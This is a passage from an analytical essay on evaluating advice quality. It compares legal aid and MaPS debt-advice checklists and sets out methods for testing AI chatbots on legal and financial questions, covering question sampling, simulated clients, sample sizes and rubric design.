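The advisers' union Unite complained that the monitoring was bureaucratic. After the peer assessment scheme, MaPS gathered feedback from more than 85 advisers, supervisors and quality managers. They asked why they had to write multi-page letters confirming their advice, with all the case notes included. They thought experienced advisers faced too many file checks, and felt that MaPS didn't trust them or understand how they worked.

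MaPS made several concessions. It dropped the requirement that supervisors check three files per adviser every month, and limited the yearly assessment of supervisors to their first two years in the job. It also shifted its focus from individual advisers to the provider's own checks.

A checklist tends to produce paperwork, because advisers have to leave evidence for every item they want marked. Recording that the client heard about data protection, for example, takes time away from the client's debts. A chatbot's transcript provides this evidence without extra work.

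Advisers also wanted clearer minimum requirements, and this is the best argument for a checklist, because they can see in advance what the assessor will look for and afterwards what they missed. One provider's score fell below 80% in July 2023. It worked with a MaPS manager to improve its telephone scripts, case recording and fact sheets, and by September its score had risen. Some of the gain may have come from better notes rather than better advice, but an overall rating alone would have given the provider less to work on.

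Checklists also help assessors notice questions that the adviser didn't ask, because an assessor who has to mark an item on court papers will check whether the adviser asked about them.

Providers have kept asking for both more precision and more freedom. *MaPS Standards Update* (Dickinson, 2025) summarises responses to a draft of the new standards. Some respondents worried that the section on delivering the service was too prescriptive, and that terms in it such as "sufficiently probed" and "urgent" were ambiguous. Both worries are reasonable, since a list of required questions would make clear what "sufficiently probed" means but would also make advisers ask some clients unnecessary questions.

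### Checklist score or overall rating

The legal aid scheme and the MaPS scheme treat serious mistakes very differently. Under the MaPS scheme, a debt adviser can miss an urgent court date, fail to ask about the client's income, give inaccurate advice and leave out the best option, and the case still scores 84% if the adviser meets the other 21 standards. That is above the target that applied from February 2024. If another adviser gets all of that right except for the value of the client's car, but skips four formalities, such as explaining the scope of the session and mentioning digital tools, the case scores 80%. A legal aid reviewer would surely rank the two cases the other way round.

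Unlike the Legal Aid Agency, MaPS then also averages the scores across cases, so that one poor case does not unduly penalise a provider whose other work is good. Its managers still discuss any case that scores below 80%.

An overall rating can also reflect things the checklist leaves out. The FCA found that the MaPS scorecard barely covered the quality of communication with clients, though the standards included it. An assessor who found a letter baffling could have nowhere on the scorecard to record that, but a reviewer giving an overall rating can mark the letter down.

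A rating can hide disagreement, since two reviewers who both give a 3 may have different faults in mind. A checklist makes such disagreements visible to anyone who looks at the individual items as well as the total.

An evaluator can record both the percentage of standards met and whether the advice as a whole was suitable. MaPS planned to do this at the start of the test period, but the score used in the contracts since 2023 is the percentage alone. Keeping the overall judgement would have exposed cases like the 84% one above, where an assessor ticks 21 of 25 boxes but would still call the advice unsuitable. Several such cases would suggest that the checklist omits something important or gives trivial items too much weight.

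## Choosing the questions and recording the advice

Legal aid reviewers mark cases that clients have already brought, and the Legal Aid Agency picks those cases at random from the provider's own list. Someone testing a chatbot usually has no such list and must decide what to ask it. This decision can affect the score more than the marking does. If a system answers 95% of routine benefits questions well but only half of urgent eviction questions, it could score from 50% to 95%, depending on the mix of questions.

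The evaluator should first decide whose questions the score is meant to cover. A debt charity's clients ask different questions than the general public does, so a sample of one group's questions may poorly represent the other's.

### Where the questions come from

Real questions, taken from a charity's webchat or a chatbot's logs, best show how people describe their problems. People ramble, misuse legal terms and ask about the letter that frightens them instead of the one that matters. But a log covers only the people who reached that service. It also rarely includes anything about them beyond what they typed, so a grader can't tell whether a missing fact would have changed the advice. Deleting dates and addresses to protect their privacy may remove facts the answer depends on. If the questions come from a public forum, the model may have been trained on them and their replies.

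Questions written by experts avoid these problems, but experts know which facts matter and tend to include them. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions on law and finance, covering 114 countries and dependencies. They used questions that they or their colleagues would ask, and questions that clients bring to them. Each question had to require substantial analysis, which rules out much of what the public asks. The person asking is an expert in 53% of the legal questions and 74% of the finance ones. A score on this set mainly measures how well a system handles professionals' difficult problems.

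Akyürek and colleagues also report scores for the harder half of the questions, those on which the tested models scored lowest on average. The best legal score was 0.50 out of 1 on all the questions and 0.37 on the harder half. Those models are now out of date, but any group of models tested this way would show a gap, because the harder half is selected for their low scores. Such a set helps distinguish between strong systems, but it doesn't measure the quality of typical advice.

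With an invented client, the evaluator knows all the facts and can bring the same case to every adviser. However, the researchers may choose a problem that is tidier than most people's. A good compromise is to start from a real question and have an expert invent the rest of the person's circumstances.

A random draw may contain few of the cases in which bad advice does the most harm. The Legal Aid Agency therefore draws files at random within types of case. Its standard list of 15 criminal files includes four from the Crown Court and at most two in which the work ended at the police station. The agency adjusts this mix to the provider's workload. In Scotland, according to Paterson, a civil lawyer's sample also includes a tenth of their files on clients likely to be vulnerable, such as asylum seekers.

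An evaluator who tests a larger share of urgent cases than clients bring has to correct for this afterwards. Suppose 20% of clients' cases are urgent, and the system gives seriously flawed advice in 20% of those and 2% of the rest. Clients then get seriously flawed advice in 5.6% of cases (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%). The uncorrected rate from a test with equal numbers of urgent and other cases would be 11%, nearly twice the true rate.

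### Place, date and wording

People often forget to say where they live. In 2026 the consumer body Which? asked five AI tools about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information that didn't apply there. Two of them described insurers checking the previous 60 to 180 days of medical history, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their question writers to hint at the user's location, partly to make the marking less subjective. An evaluator can ask some questions with and without the location, and the difference in scores shows how much the system relies on being told it. The evaluator also needs to know whether the system could already see the user's location.

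Every case also needs a date. In the same test by Which?, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Graders should mark an answer by the law on the day the system gave it, just as legal aid reviewers use the standard in place at the time. If the evaluator reuses the questions a year later, an expert must check the criteria again. Some questions should concern rules that changed recently, because a model may have learned the old versions.

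Clients also get facts wrong. In September 2025 Which? asked six tools how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", although the annual limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on the full £25,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that each of the test's four topics included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording, or four of the 40 questions. The researchers chose that share, but someone with access to real logs could count how often such mistakes occur.

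### One answer or a whole conversation

A question that supplies all the relevant facts can't test whether the system would have asked for them. It also reveals which facts matter, and working that out may be the hardest part of the problem. Many tenants who are two months behind with the rent and have had a broken boiler since January would mention only the rent. A question that also mentions the boiler gives the adviser the basis of a possible counterclaim.

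In one of its 2026 questions, Which? asked how much the user could borrow for a mortgage but withheld some facts about the user. If a tool asked for them, the researchers told it that the user was employed, earned £35,000 and had saved £10,000. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both the salary and the deposit, while Gemini and AI Overviews at first asked only for the salary. The researchers would not have seen this difference if the question had included both figures.

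About 30% of the conversations in PRBench have more than one turn, but they don't test whether a system can conduct a long conversation. The experts held them with one of three open-source models, and graders mark only the final reply, which the system under test writes. That system gets whatever facts the other model's questions brought out, so PRBench tests whether it can use a long conversation that another model conducted.

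Grading single answers takes less work and gives every system the same text. It also matches how some people use chatbots, asking once and then leaving. Whole conversations are a better test when the advice depends on finding out facts, but they are harder to compare, because one system may learn about a client's broken boiler straight away while another never asks. The grader should then mark the advice against everything the client could have told the adviser, including facts that never came up.

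For this, the evaluator needs a fact sheet for each client. An invented housing case might look like this:

| When the client mentions it | Fact |
|---|---|
| At the start | The landlord wants them out because they are behind with the rent |
| If the adviser asks about it | The flat is in Leeds, they owe two months' rent, and the boiler has been broken since January |
| If the adviser explains why it matters | They have other debts and have stopped opening the letters |
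| Never, because they don't know | Whether the landlord protected the deposit |

The last row stops whoever plays the client from making up an answer.

### Actors and programs as clients

The legal aid pilot of 1997 to 1999 shows how much preparation simulated clients need. Moorhead and colleagues recruited four people from acting and market research. They interviewed candidates and had them take part in a mock advice session and record what happened. In training, the recruits learned not to steer the adviser and used role-play to practise responding to different approaches. The researchers wrote detailed scenarios on debt, employment, housing and personal injury, with local information for each area.

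The team chose the 45 organisations mainly at random, but left out any that were too far from the main city in each region, because the actors travelled by public transport and had to make up to three visits a day. The results are therefore weak evidence about advice in remote places. Every organisation had agreed in its contract to receive such visits, without knowing when, and the time it spent on an actor counted as paid work. Sherr and Paterson warn that the method raises ethical problems without such an agreement.

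After a visit, the actor reported on the waiting time, the reception staff and the adviser's attitude and apparent competence. The actor also described the advice, but did not have to decide whether it was legally correct. The project's peer reviewers did that, using the actor's report and any letters the adviser had sent. Because the reviewers relied on the actor's account, an adviser could lose credit for a warning that the actor forgot to report.

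In AI evaluations, a second language model can play the client. The evaluator gives it the fact sheet and instructions on how the client talks, what they want and when to stop. The simulated client exchanges messages with the system under test until it has an answer or reaches a limit on turns. The software saves the transcript, so graders don't have to rely on an actor's memory, and the evaluator can run thousands of conversations. The simulated client can also present the benefits and immigration problems that the pilot had to leave out.

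However, a language model playing the client may be more articulate and patient than most people. It may also give away facts too early, invent new ones or start advising itself. Someone should read a random sample of the transcripts to find out how often these faults occur. The evaluator should set the rules for discarding a conversation before seeing any grades, to avoid the temptation to discard the ones that make a favoured system look bad. Even if the model follows its fact sheet perfectly, the results may not predict how real people would fare.

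### What 12 files can show

A legal aid reviewer marks 12 files from a random list of 15, three of them spares. The Legal Aid Agency says that Ministry of Justice statisticians checked this number, and that it gives at least 97.5% confidence that the rating accurately reflects the provider's overall quality. The agency does not set out the calculation, and the statisticians' work does not appear to be public. It is also unclear whether "accurate" means exactly the right rating out of five or only the right side of the pass mark. A sample-size calculation also cannot show that another reviewer would have marked the same files the same way.

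Twelve files are too few to detect uncommon but serious failures. If a share *p* of a provider's files is seriously flawed, the probability that *n* files picked at random are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A provider that badly fails one client in ten would therefore have a clean sample of 12 files 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

The same provider would have exactly one flawed file in 38% of samples, and two or more in 34%. One or two poor files can be enough for a provider to fail, so its rating could easily depend on which files were drawn. These figures assume that the provider has many closed files. If it had only 40, four of them flawed, the chance of a sample with no flawed files would still be 22%.

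| Share of answers seriously flawed | Chance that 12 random cases show none | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 11 |
| 10% | 28% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 2% | 78% | 149 |
| 1% | 89% | 299 |

If every answer in a sample is sound, the evaluator can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, that limit is 22% after 12 sound answers and about 1% after 299. For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

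Measuring how common a flaw is takes more cases than finding one example of it. If three answers in 300 are seriously flawed, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 3%.

Legal aid schemes use small samples because reading a file takes a long time. Paterson reported in 2019 that assessors read six files per lawyer in South Africa, and eight for criminal work or five for civil work in Scotland. He gave the number for a provider in England and Wales as 15, but the number is now 12. Sherr and Paterson warn that one bad file can distort the result of a five-file sample, which is why a Scottish firm that does badly at first gets a larger review before it can receive a final fail.

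A chatbot can answer 300 questions in an afternoon, so the main limit is the graders' time. The graders could check all 300 answers for a short list of serious errors and fully mark a random sample of 60.

### Repeating questions and recording the set-up

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one answer per question is not enough. Akyürek and colleagues ran their whole evaluation three times and reported each model's average with a 95% confidence interval.

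Asking each question several times helps to explain an error rate. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are seriously flawed. The system may get the same tenth of the questions wrong every time, in which case the developer can look for a topic it handles badly. Or it may get any question wrong one time in ten, in which case errors can occur on any topic. Asking three times will often miss an occasional error, though. If a system gets a question wrong one time in ten, all three answers will be sound 73% of the time.

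Adding questions usually makes the overall score more precise than repeating the same ones. Suppose the questions differ in difficulty, so their average scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points, while the scores of repeated answers to the same question have one of 10. The standard error, which measures how far the overall score is likely to be off by chance, is the square root of (20² + 10²/*k*)/*n*, for *n* questions asked *k* times each. With 100 questions asked once, it is 2.2 points. Asking each three times reduces it only to 2.1, while asking 300 different questions once reduces it to 1.3. But an expert has to write each new question and its criteria, whereas a repeat only needs marking.

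Evaluators also need to record which system gave each answer. A product can change without notice, and its free and paid versions may use different models. The record should include the date, the product and model version, the operator's instructions, the reasoning effort, and whether web search was on. Akyürek and colleagues gave each model up to five attempts to answer, and lowered the reasoning effort from high to low on the last attempt. Some answers may therefore have come from the lower setting, and readers could identify them only if the setting was noted beside each answer. They also found that web search raised the scores of two of the three models they tried it with.

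These details matter when someone disputes a result. OpenAI told Which? that ChatGPT had given different results in the company's own tests with search switched on. Without a full record from both sides, nobody can tell whether search explains the difference.

For its 2025 test, Which? used a UK internet address and reset the computer to the same clean state between runs, so that one question could not affect the next. Laughlin adds that the team kept the text of each answer and a video of each search. Resetting the computer makes the answers easier to compare, but it tests the tools as a new user would find them. Someone whose chatbot has stored details of their job, home and debts may get better advice, or advice based on outdated facts.

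### Answers from human practitioners

A score of 68% means little unless the evaluator knows what a competent adviser would score on the same questions. A chatbot with that score is doing well if good advisers would get 70% under the same marking, but not if they would get 95%. Which? described its 2026 test as a contest between its journalists and the chatbots, but published scores only for the chatbots.

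The comparison answers should come from several ordinary practitioners, since one lawyer may be unusually good or careless. Volunteers may not be typical. The solicitors' firms that volunteered for the study by Moorhead and colleagues tended to be among the larger and more committed ones doing legal aid work. Anyone who helped write the criteria for a case should not answer it, because they know what earns marks.

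Practitioners whose advice is compared with a chatbot's should get the same case and be able to work as they normally do. If the chatbot can question a simulated client, for example, a lawyer should be able to as well, because answering a vague paragraph without asking anything is an unfamiliar task for lawyers. Practitioners should also have their usual reference books and databases, and the evaluator should record how long they take. Graders should not know which answers came from people.

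People who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual, or less carefully if nobody is paying them. The advisers in the pilot did not know which client was an actor, but this is hard to arrange for written answers. Paying advisers their normal rate at least removes one reason for poor effort. A charity's web page on the same problem is also worth grading, because many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have read a page like that rather than seen a lawyer.

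### Two consumer tests with different questions

In both Which? tests, experts marked the answers for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and proper warnings, and combined the marks into a score out of 100.

| Tool | September 2025: 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights | 2026: 15 questions on personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 |
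| Gemini | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested |

Perplexity went from first to joint last. The questions may not be the only reason, since the tools had changed and the marking criteria differed slightly. But the scores of Google's two tools suggest the topics mattered. Laughlin reports that in 2025 AI Overviews did better on law and health, while Gemini did better on money and on consumer rights and travel. AI Overviews finished one point ahead overall, but a test on money alone would have put Gemini ahead, as the 2026 test did, by five points.

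The 2025 score for AI Overviews also covers only 28 of the 40 questions, because Google does not show a summary for every search. Which? adjusted the score in proportion and treated it as comparable with the others. The comparison is fair only if the other 12 questions were about as hard as those 28. If Google tends to leave out summaries on difficult questions, AI Overviews had an easier test. Comparing all six tools on the same 28 questions would have avoided the problem.

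In 2026, Which? chose its questions from search trends. Search engines get many short, general questions, and the AI tools did best on three of these: how to clear debts, what equity release is, and how much the state pension currently is. A good list of general tips on debt is weak evidence that a tool can advise someone with six creditors and a court date on which debt to deal with first.

Fifteen questions are too few to rank tools with similar scores. If Copilot had scored 60 points less on a single question, its average would have dropped from 66 to 62, below AI Overviews. Google objected that 15 questions is "not a representative sample size", but whether a sample is representative depends mainly on how the evaluator chooses it. Even 1,500 questions from the same search trends would still include few of people's own problems. One answer is enough to prove that a tool can make a particular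 mistake, as when the researchers asked for the best savings rates and ChatGPT named a product that did not exist. To find out how often it does this, they would have to ask a few hundred such questions.

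## Writing the criteria

After choosing the questions and collecting the answers, an evaluator still has to decide what a good answer contains. It is safer to start from how practitioners react to real answers than to ask an expert to write a list from memory, which is quick but unreliable. In *Measuring What Matters*, for example, Hagan reports that when Stanford researchers asked legal experts and members of the public what matters in AI answers, both groups gave citations a low priority, even though legal experts often assume that a credible answer needs citations to statutes and cases.

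### From marked answers to draft criteria

The evaluator begins by gathering practitioners who do this kind of work now or did it recently. Sherr and Paterson consider it essential that the people who will mark files also help write the criteria and decide what evidence would satisfy each one. The group can be small. For *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (2026), Steenhuis and Harvey spent 90 minutes with seven Oregon State Bar staff, who tried out a tool that refers people to lawyers. The staff noticed faults that a lawyer reading only for legal errors could easily miss, such as unexplained acronyms and questions about things the person had already said.

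Next, the practitioners each rate the same 20 or so real answers, some from AI systems and some from people, without knowing which are which. They give each answer an overall rating and write down their reasons. They should work separately and without a criteria sheet, since a sheet would influence what they notice. The set should include bad answers, because good ones reveal little about which mistakes do harm.

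The evaluator then decides which reasons should become draft criteria. If four of five practitioners marked a reply down for ignoring a court date, that reason clearly should. If one praised a reply for quoting the statute and another called the quotation clutter, they need to discuss whether the client would be worse off without it.

Draft criteria need testing on new answers, because they will fit the ones they came from. The Scottish Legal Aid Board did something similar in 2003, before reviewing its public defenders. A working party drafted the criteria, leading practitioners revised them, and another group, working in pairs, tested them on case files. In a test on AI answers, two practitioners can rate each answer as a whole and then mark it against the criteria. If they often disagree on a criterion, its wording is probably vague. If an answer meets nearly every criterion and both practitioners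 still think it poor, the list is missing something.

After revising the criteria, the evaluator tests them again on fresh answers, because agreement in one session is weak evidence that reviewers will keep agreeing. The Scottish pairs largely agreed at their workshop, but in the later pilot one of the two reviewers failed considerably more files than the other, partly because they were using different pass marks. If a criterion changes after the real evaluation has begun, the evaluator has to mark all the earlier answers again to avoid judging later systems by different criteria.

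### Three rubrics for AI advice

The Stanford Legal Design Lab, which Hagan directs, came closest to this procedure when it developed its rubric for answers to legal questions. The lab started with 22 possible criteria. Then 46 members of the public tried AI tools and commented on how useful and trustworthy the tools were, 21 legal professionals ranked the criteria by importance, and legal experts rated real AI answers.

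PRBench, the set of legal and financial questions by Akyürek and colleagues, has separate criteria for every question. So does LexRubric, a benchmark for Chinese law (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| | Hagan's rubric | PRBench | LexRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Any legal question from the public | 500 on law, 600 on finance | 473 from consultations, 176 in the style of the bar exam |
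| Criteria | 22 at the start, the same for every question | 19,356, with 10 to 30 per question | 12,337, with 19 per question on average |
| Categories | 6 | 8 for law, 7 for finance | 6 |
| Expert check | 21 professionals ranked the criteria | A second expert edited them, and an independent expert accepted or rejected each one | Three experts worked on each question in turn |

The categories overlap a good deal. PRBench has separate categories for stating the law, applying it to the facts, getting the procedure right, being useful in practice, handling uncertainty and disclosing risks. LexRubric covers accuracy, reasoning, completeness, clarity, compliance with the task, and ethics and safety. About two-thirds of its criteria concern accuracy or reasoning, and only 5% concern clarity. Hagan's rubric gives much more space to what a layperson can do with the answer. The list in the Stanford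 Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* has grown to 24 criteria, including plain language, clear tasks, referrals to services, and encouragement to act.

Hagan's results support that emphasis. People benefited more from an answer that told them what to do next than from one that was merely correct. She even says that a slightly less precise answer with clear steps is better than an accurate one without them. But she also found that the most harmful errors were wrong deadlines, court names and procedural steps. A clear instruction to file a form by the wrong date is easy to follow and may cause someone to lose their case. A rubric therefore needs separate criteria for whether an answer gives the next step and whether that step is correct.

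She also found that too many warnings to consult a lawyer can discourage people from doing anything, and most people who ask online don't have a lawyer. The lab's list still includes a criterion for such a warning, which lawyers and regulators routinely ask for. One sentence of warning is hardly excessive, but a generic line telling people to see a lawyer meets the criterion as easily as the name of a free local service, which would help more.

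In PRBench, a professional wrote each question and its criteria, and a second expert edited both. Software then checked the criteria against the drafting rules. An expert who had not worked on the question then agreed or disagreed with each criterion and gave a reason. These experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria, which leaves about one disputed criterion per question, since each question has nearly 18. This check covers only the listed criteria, so a reviewer may not notice that one is missing.

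LexRubric's experts first wrote a reference answer to each question. Several of them then drafted criteria independently, and the team merged the drafts. To test the criteria, Chen and colleagues scored answers from three versions of the same model, one large, one medium and one small. They looked for faults in the criteria if the larger versions did not score higher or if all three scored much the same. An AI tool suggested repairs, and legal experts approved them. Chen and colleagues dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. Of the 872 questions the experts worked on, 649 remain.

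This test finds vague criteria cheaply, but it relies on the larger model giving the better answer. If the small model gave better advice on some question, criteria that correctly scored it higher would be marked down. Dropping questions on which all the models do equally well also removes some that a debt adviser gets every day. Testing the criteria on pairs of answers that practitioners have already ranked would be more reliable but more expensive. The experts' work on LexRubric already cost about $154,000, or $177 for each of the 872 questions.

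### General criteria and criteria for one case

A general criterion applies to every case. For example, one of the Stanford lab's criteria is that the answer does not misrepresent any procedural step. A criterion written for a single case might be that the answer tells the tenant to return the defence form even though the deadline has passed. The criteria in the legal aid sheet and the MaPS standards are general.

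General criteria take little work to write, since one list covers thousands of questions. They also allow comparisons between topics and don't go out of date when a rule changes. But graders need to know the subject to apply them. A grader can't mark "does not misrepresent any procedural step" without knowing the procedure, and two graders who know it equally well may still disagree about which omissions make an answer misleading.

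With criteria for one case, the expert does most of this work in advance. A careful grader with no legal training can check whether the answer mentions the form. But an expert has to write the criteria for each question and keep them current, and there is again a danger that the list becomes an answer key.

Most evaluations need both kinds, and LexRubric shows a good way to combine them. Before writing criteria for any question, its experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, including emergencies, missing information, unclear jurisdiction, and requests for help with something unlawful. The standard on emergencies distinguishes a clear emergency, a possible one and none at all, with an appropriate response to each. The experts then wrote some criteria from these standards and others from the facts of the case. This makes two experts who each write criteria for an urgent eviction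 more likely to agree on how much urgency the answer should convey.

### Rules for a good criterion

PRBench and LexRubric have nearly the same drafting rules, and anyone writing criteria for advice should adopt most of them.

Each criterion should cover one thing. If a criterion requires the answer to tell the tenant to attend the hearing and to take proof of income, an answer that gives only the first instruction scores the same as one that gives neither. Splitting the criterion in two solves this. The rule is hard to follow. In a sample task that Akyürek and colleagues print, one criterion requires all four steps of a plan, so an answer with three steps earns no more than an answer with none. In a LexRubric example about a car that secures three debts, one criterion requires the answer both to cite an article of the civil code and to state the rule in it. The sample answer stated the rule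 without citing the article and got no credit. Chen and colleagues' own rules give bundling a citation with other requirements as an example of what to avoid.

A grader should be able to mark the criterion from the answer alone. For example, "says that the form is due within 14 days" is better than "gives the correct deadline", which the grader would have to look up. The mark should also be yes or no. Words such as "clearly", "adequately" and "fully" make this harder because graders may interpret them differently. Akyürek and colleagues' test is whether most readers would agree on the mark. Some qualities, such as whether a frightened person could follow the explanation, fail that test however the criterion is worded, so they belong in the overall rating.

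No point should count twice. In the car example, an answer earns 8 points for saying that the repairer's claim comes first, 8 for saying that the mortgage beats the later pledge, and 10 for putting all three in order, though the first two statements already give the order. The sample answer's whole score of 26 came from these three criteria. Double counting is hard to see when reading the list from top to bottom. One way to find it is to ask, for each pair of criteria, whether an answer could sensibly meet one and fail the other.

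A criterion should also give credit for every defensible answer. For advice, this often means including "or" in the criterion, as in "tells the tenant to ring a free legal service or to ask for the duty lawyer at court". This still follows the rule that each criterion should test one thing, because either action meets the same need. Listing examples after "such as" also allows for different answers, provided graders know that an answer need not include every example, which LexRubric's marking instructions state explicitly.

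Some choices in an answer affect what the rest of it should say. In financial research, for example, the right figure can depend on which definition an analyst adopts. The rubrics in *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) list the right figure for each acceptable definition and require each answer to use the same definition throughout. Similarly, a debt adviser may reasonably suggest either a repayment plan or a formal insolvency procedure to some clients, but the next steps must match the option suggested.

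### Missing facts, harmful statements and silence

The Stanford lab's rubric has a criterion for drawing out key missing information, but its list of faults has no equivalent. The criterion's wording leaves the grader to decide which information is key. A criterion written for a single case should name the missing fact that the AI needs to draw out.

A fact should have a criterion if learning it would change the advice. Steenhuis and Harvey built a test around such facts by pairing a person's opening message with a hidden fact that moves the problem into another area of law. In one pair, someone has hurt their knee and thinks they may have torn something, which sounds like an ordinary injury claim. The hidden fact is that it happened while they were stocking shelves at work, which makes it a workers' compensation claim. An expert can find such facts on paper by changing one detail of a case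 at a time and noting when the advice changes. Asking about facts that make no difference should not earn credit, or systems will score well by asking people a long list of questions.

An answer can deal with a missing fact by asking for it, but PRBench's category for uncertainty also accepts stating an assumption or setting out what happens in each case. That is fair to a chatbot that can reply only once. LexRubric's experts distinguish uncertainty that a question could remove from uncertainty that nobody can remove, such as how a judge will exercise discretion. In the second case, the answer should admit the uncertainty rather than question the client.

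Some criteria describe harmful statements that an answer should not contain. Both benchmarks word these criteria so that "yes" means the answer made the mistake. In one LexRubric case, a man's former friend is suing him to recover money that the man says was a gift. A harmful answer would tell him to admit that the money was a loan in the hope of paying less interest. Graders can easily tick the wrong box on these criteria, so it helps to print them separately under a heading such as "Faults".

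True statements can also be harmful. Hagan's example is telling tenants that they are allowed to withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, which is true in many US states. A tenant who tries it may misjudge whether the rule applies, or the landlord may start eviction proceedings. The criterion should therefore penalize an answer that mentions the right to withhold rent without mentioning these risks.

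No expert will foresee every harmful statement. Marking real answers first helps, because it reveals mistakes that systems make. The list should still end with a general item for any other statement likely to cause serious harm, and the grader should have to quote the statement. This item breaks the rule that each criterion should be a yes-or-no mark most readers would agree on, but without it a dangerous mistake that the list didn't anticipate would go unpenalized.

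A rubric should distinguish leaving out advice from giving bad advice. Suppose the question comes from a tenant who has a hearing coming up. If the rubric's only item on the hearing is the fault "tells the tenant to ignore the hearing", an answer that never mentions the hearing loses no points. If the only item is "tells the tenant to attend", that answer scores the same as one that tells the tenant to ignore it. A rubric with both items penalizes the omission once and the bad advice twice, which is deliberate because the bad advice is worse.

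Whether an answer should lose marks for leaving out a point depends on the case. The two Scottish reviewers who disagreed about gaps in files settled on a fairly relaxed rule for criminal work. A file would normally fail if three or more criteria were failed or couldn't be assessed, unless the reviewer judged that the gaps didn't matter. Graders of AI advice can be stricter, but one of those reviewers had asked whether anything in the case depended on the missing point, and that is a good question to ask about each draft criterion. If nothing depends on the point, an answer that leaves it out is shorter and probably better.

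### How many criteria

Sherr and Paterson report finding, by trial and error, that about 20 criteria suited reviewers of legal aid files. A longer list makes marking less consistent and takes more time per file, so the reviewer reads fewer files. This makes the judgement of the provider less valid, because a handful of files may not be typical. But if the list is too short, reviewers have less to guide them and their marks again become less consistent, which also makes the judgement less valid.

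The figure comes from experience, not from an experiment comparing lists of different lengths. The Legal Aid Agency's current sheets for housing and crime are a little longer.

Rubrics for grading AI answers tend to have roughly 10 to 20 criteria per question. The median in PRBench is 17 for a legal question and 16 for a financial one. LexRubric averages 22 for consultations and 10 for exam questions, presumably because a real person's problem raises more issues.

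Grading with criteria written for each case is only partly like legal aid review. A legal aid reviewer learns one list and uses it for years, while a grader with case-specific criteria meets a new list with every question. Marking 60 answers to 60 questions against 19 criteria each takes 1,140 decisions, all on different points. A reviewer who marks 12 housing files on the same 26 items makes 312. Human graders will do better with about ten criteria per case and a short general list. If a language model does the marking, the grader's patience matters less, and the length of the list is limited mainly by how many criteria the experts can write well and keep up to date. With either kind of grader, the minor points in a long list can outweigh the few that matter unless the weights correct for this.

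### Criteria written by a machine

Having a language model write the criteria might reduce the cost of $177 a question. Lee and colleagues tested this on financial research, using questions such as how heavily indebted a company would be after a takeover. In their system, experts write general guidance and screen a bank of 200 types of task, each with about six reusable criteria. For every new question, one model then drafts the criteria and researches the figures a correct answer should contain. A second model, from another company, reopens each source and recalculates each figure. If the draft keeps failing these checks, a person steps in.

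The researchers took 125 questions from three benchmarks for which experts had already written rubrics. They scored answers from eight models using both the experts' rubrics and the machine's, and compared the results.

| Benchmark | Agreement on the order of the answers (1 = same order, 0 = no relation) | Average gap between the two scores for an answer | Experts' criteria that the machine's rubric matched, including the expected figure |
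|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.62 | 19 points | 61% |
| FrontierFinance | 0.51 | 22 points | 41% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.68 | 19 points | 81% |

Five simpler ways of generating criteria matched at most 33%, 33% and 46%. Their criteria often named the right topic but left out the figure, so a plausible wrong answer would get the same credit as a correct one. Without the second model's reviews, the match on BigFinanceBench fell from 61% to 42%.

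A gap of about 20 points out of 100 is still large, but it doesn't by itself show that the machine's rubrics are poor substitutes, because the experts' rubrics were not always right. Three analysts compared the two rubrics for 45 of the questions without being told which was which. They preferred the machine's in 107 of 135 judgements and the experts' in 21, with 7 ties. Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained a factual error. In one, the expert wrote that revenue had fallen in two of Intel's divisions in 2024, when it had risen in both, so a correct answer would have lost marks.

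The comparison was not perfectly blind, because the analysts worked in-house for the project and the two rubrics used different point formats. Two of the analysts objected when the machine's rubrics gave points for intermediate steps, while the third objected when they didn't. Evaluators can choose whether to reward these steps, but in advice to the public, the final instructions should usually count for more.

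Financial research suits this method because filings and share prices supply definite figures. Much of a debt adviser's skill is knowing what a frightened client will do, which no model can look up. For legal and debt advice, it makes sense for practitioners to decide what matters, as in the marking exercise, and for a model to fill in current deadlines and thresholds with a source for each. A person should then check those sources. A model can also check the experts' own criteria for mistakes, and the Intel example suggests it would find some.

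### Whether the advice serves the person's goal

An answer can be warm and accurate without helping the person make progress. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this goal displacement and offer a simple way to detect it. The grader mentally deletes every sentence that only comforts or encourages. The answer passes if the rest is still a complete reply and fails if it is noticeably thin.

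Someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings might ask what to do first. The deletion would remove nothing important from a reply that acknowledges their fear and then tells them to claim unemployment benefit today, but it would remove the whole of a reply that says "Take time to process this, and lean on your friends."

Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. In 130 of the scenarios, a hard fact, such as an eligibility cutoff, stood in the way of what the person wanted. The displacement rate on these ranged from zero for five models to 38% for the worst, a small open model from 2024. Across all the models, it was 3% for legal questions, 4% for financial ones and 6% for housing, but 20% for education. Two outside raters reached scores close to Ariel and Laban's, so people who didn't invent the test can apply it too.

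Newer models have since overtaken these, and the best will probably seldom fail the test on a legal or debt question. But the check takes a grader only a few seconds, and it matters more for the smaller, cheaper models that a charity might run itself. The test is limited because the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and covered only the first reply, and passing doesn't show whether the advice is correct. People also don't always want practical help. When someone in the study asked only for sympathy, one model responded with unwanted problem-solving 42% of the time.

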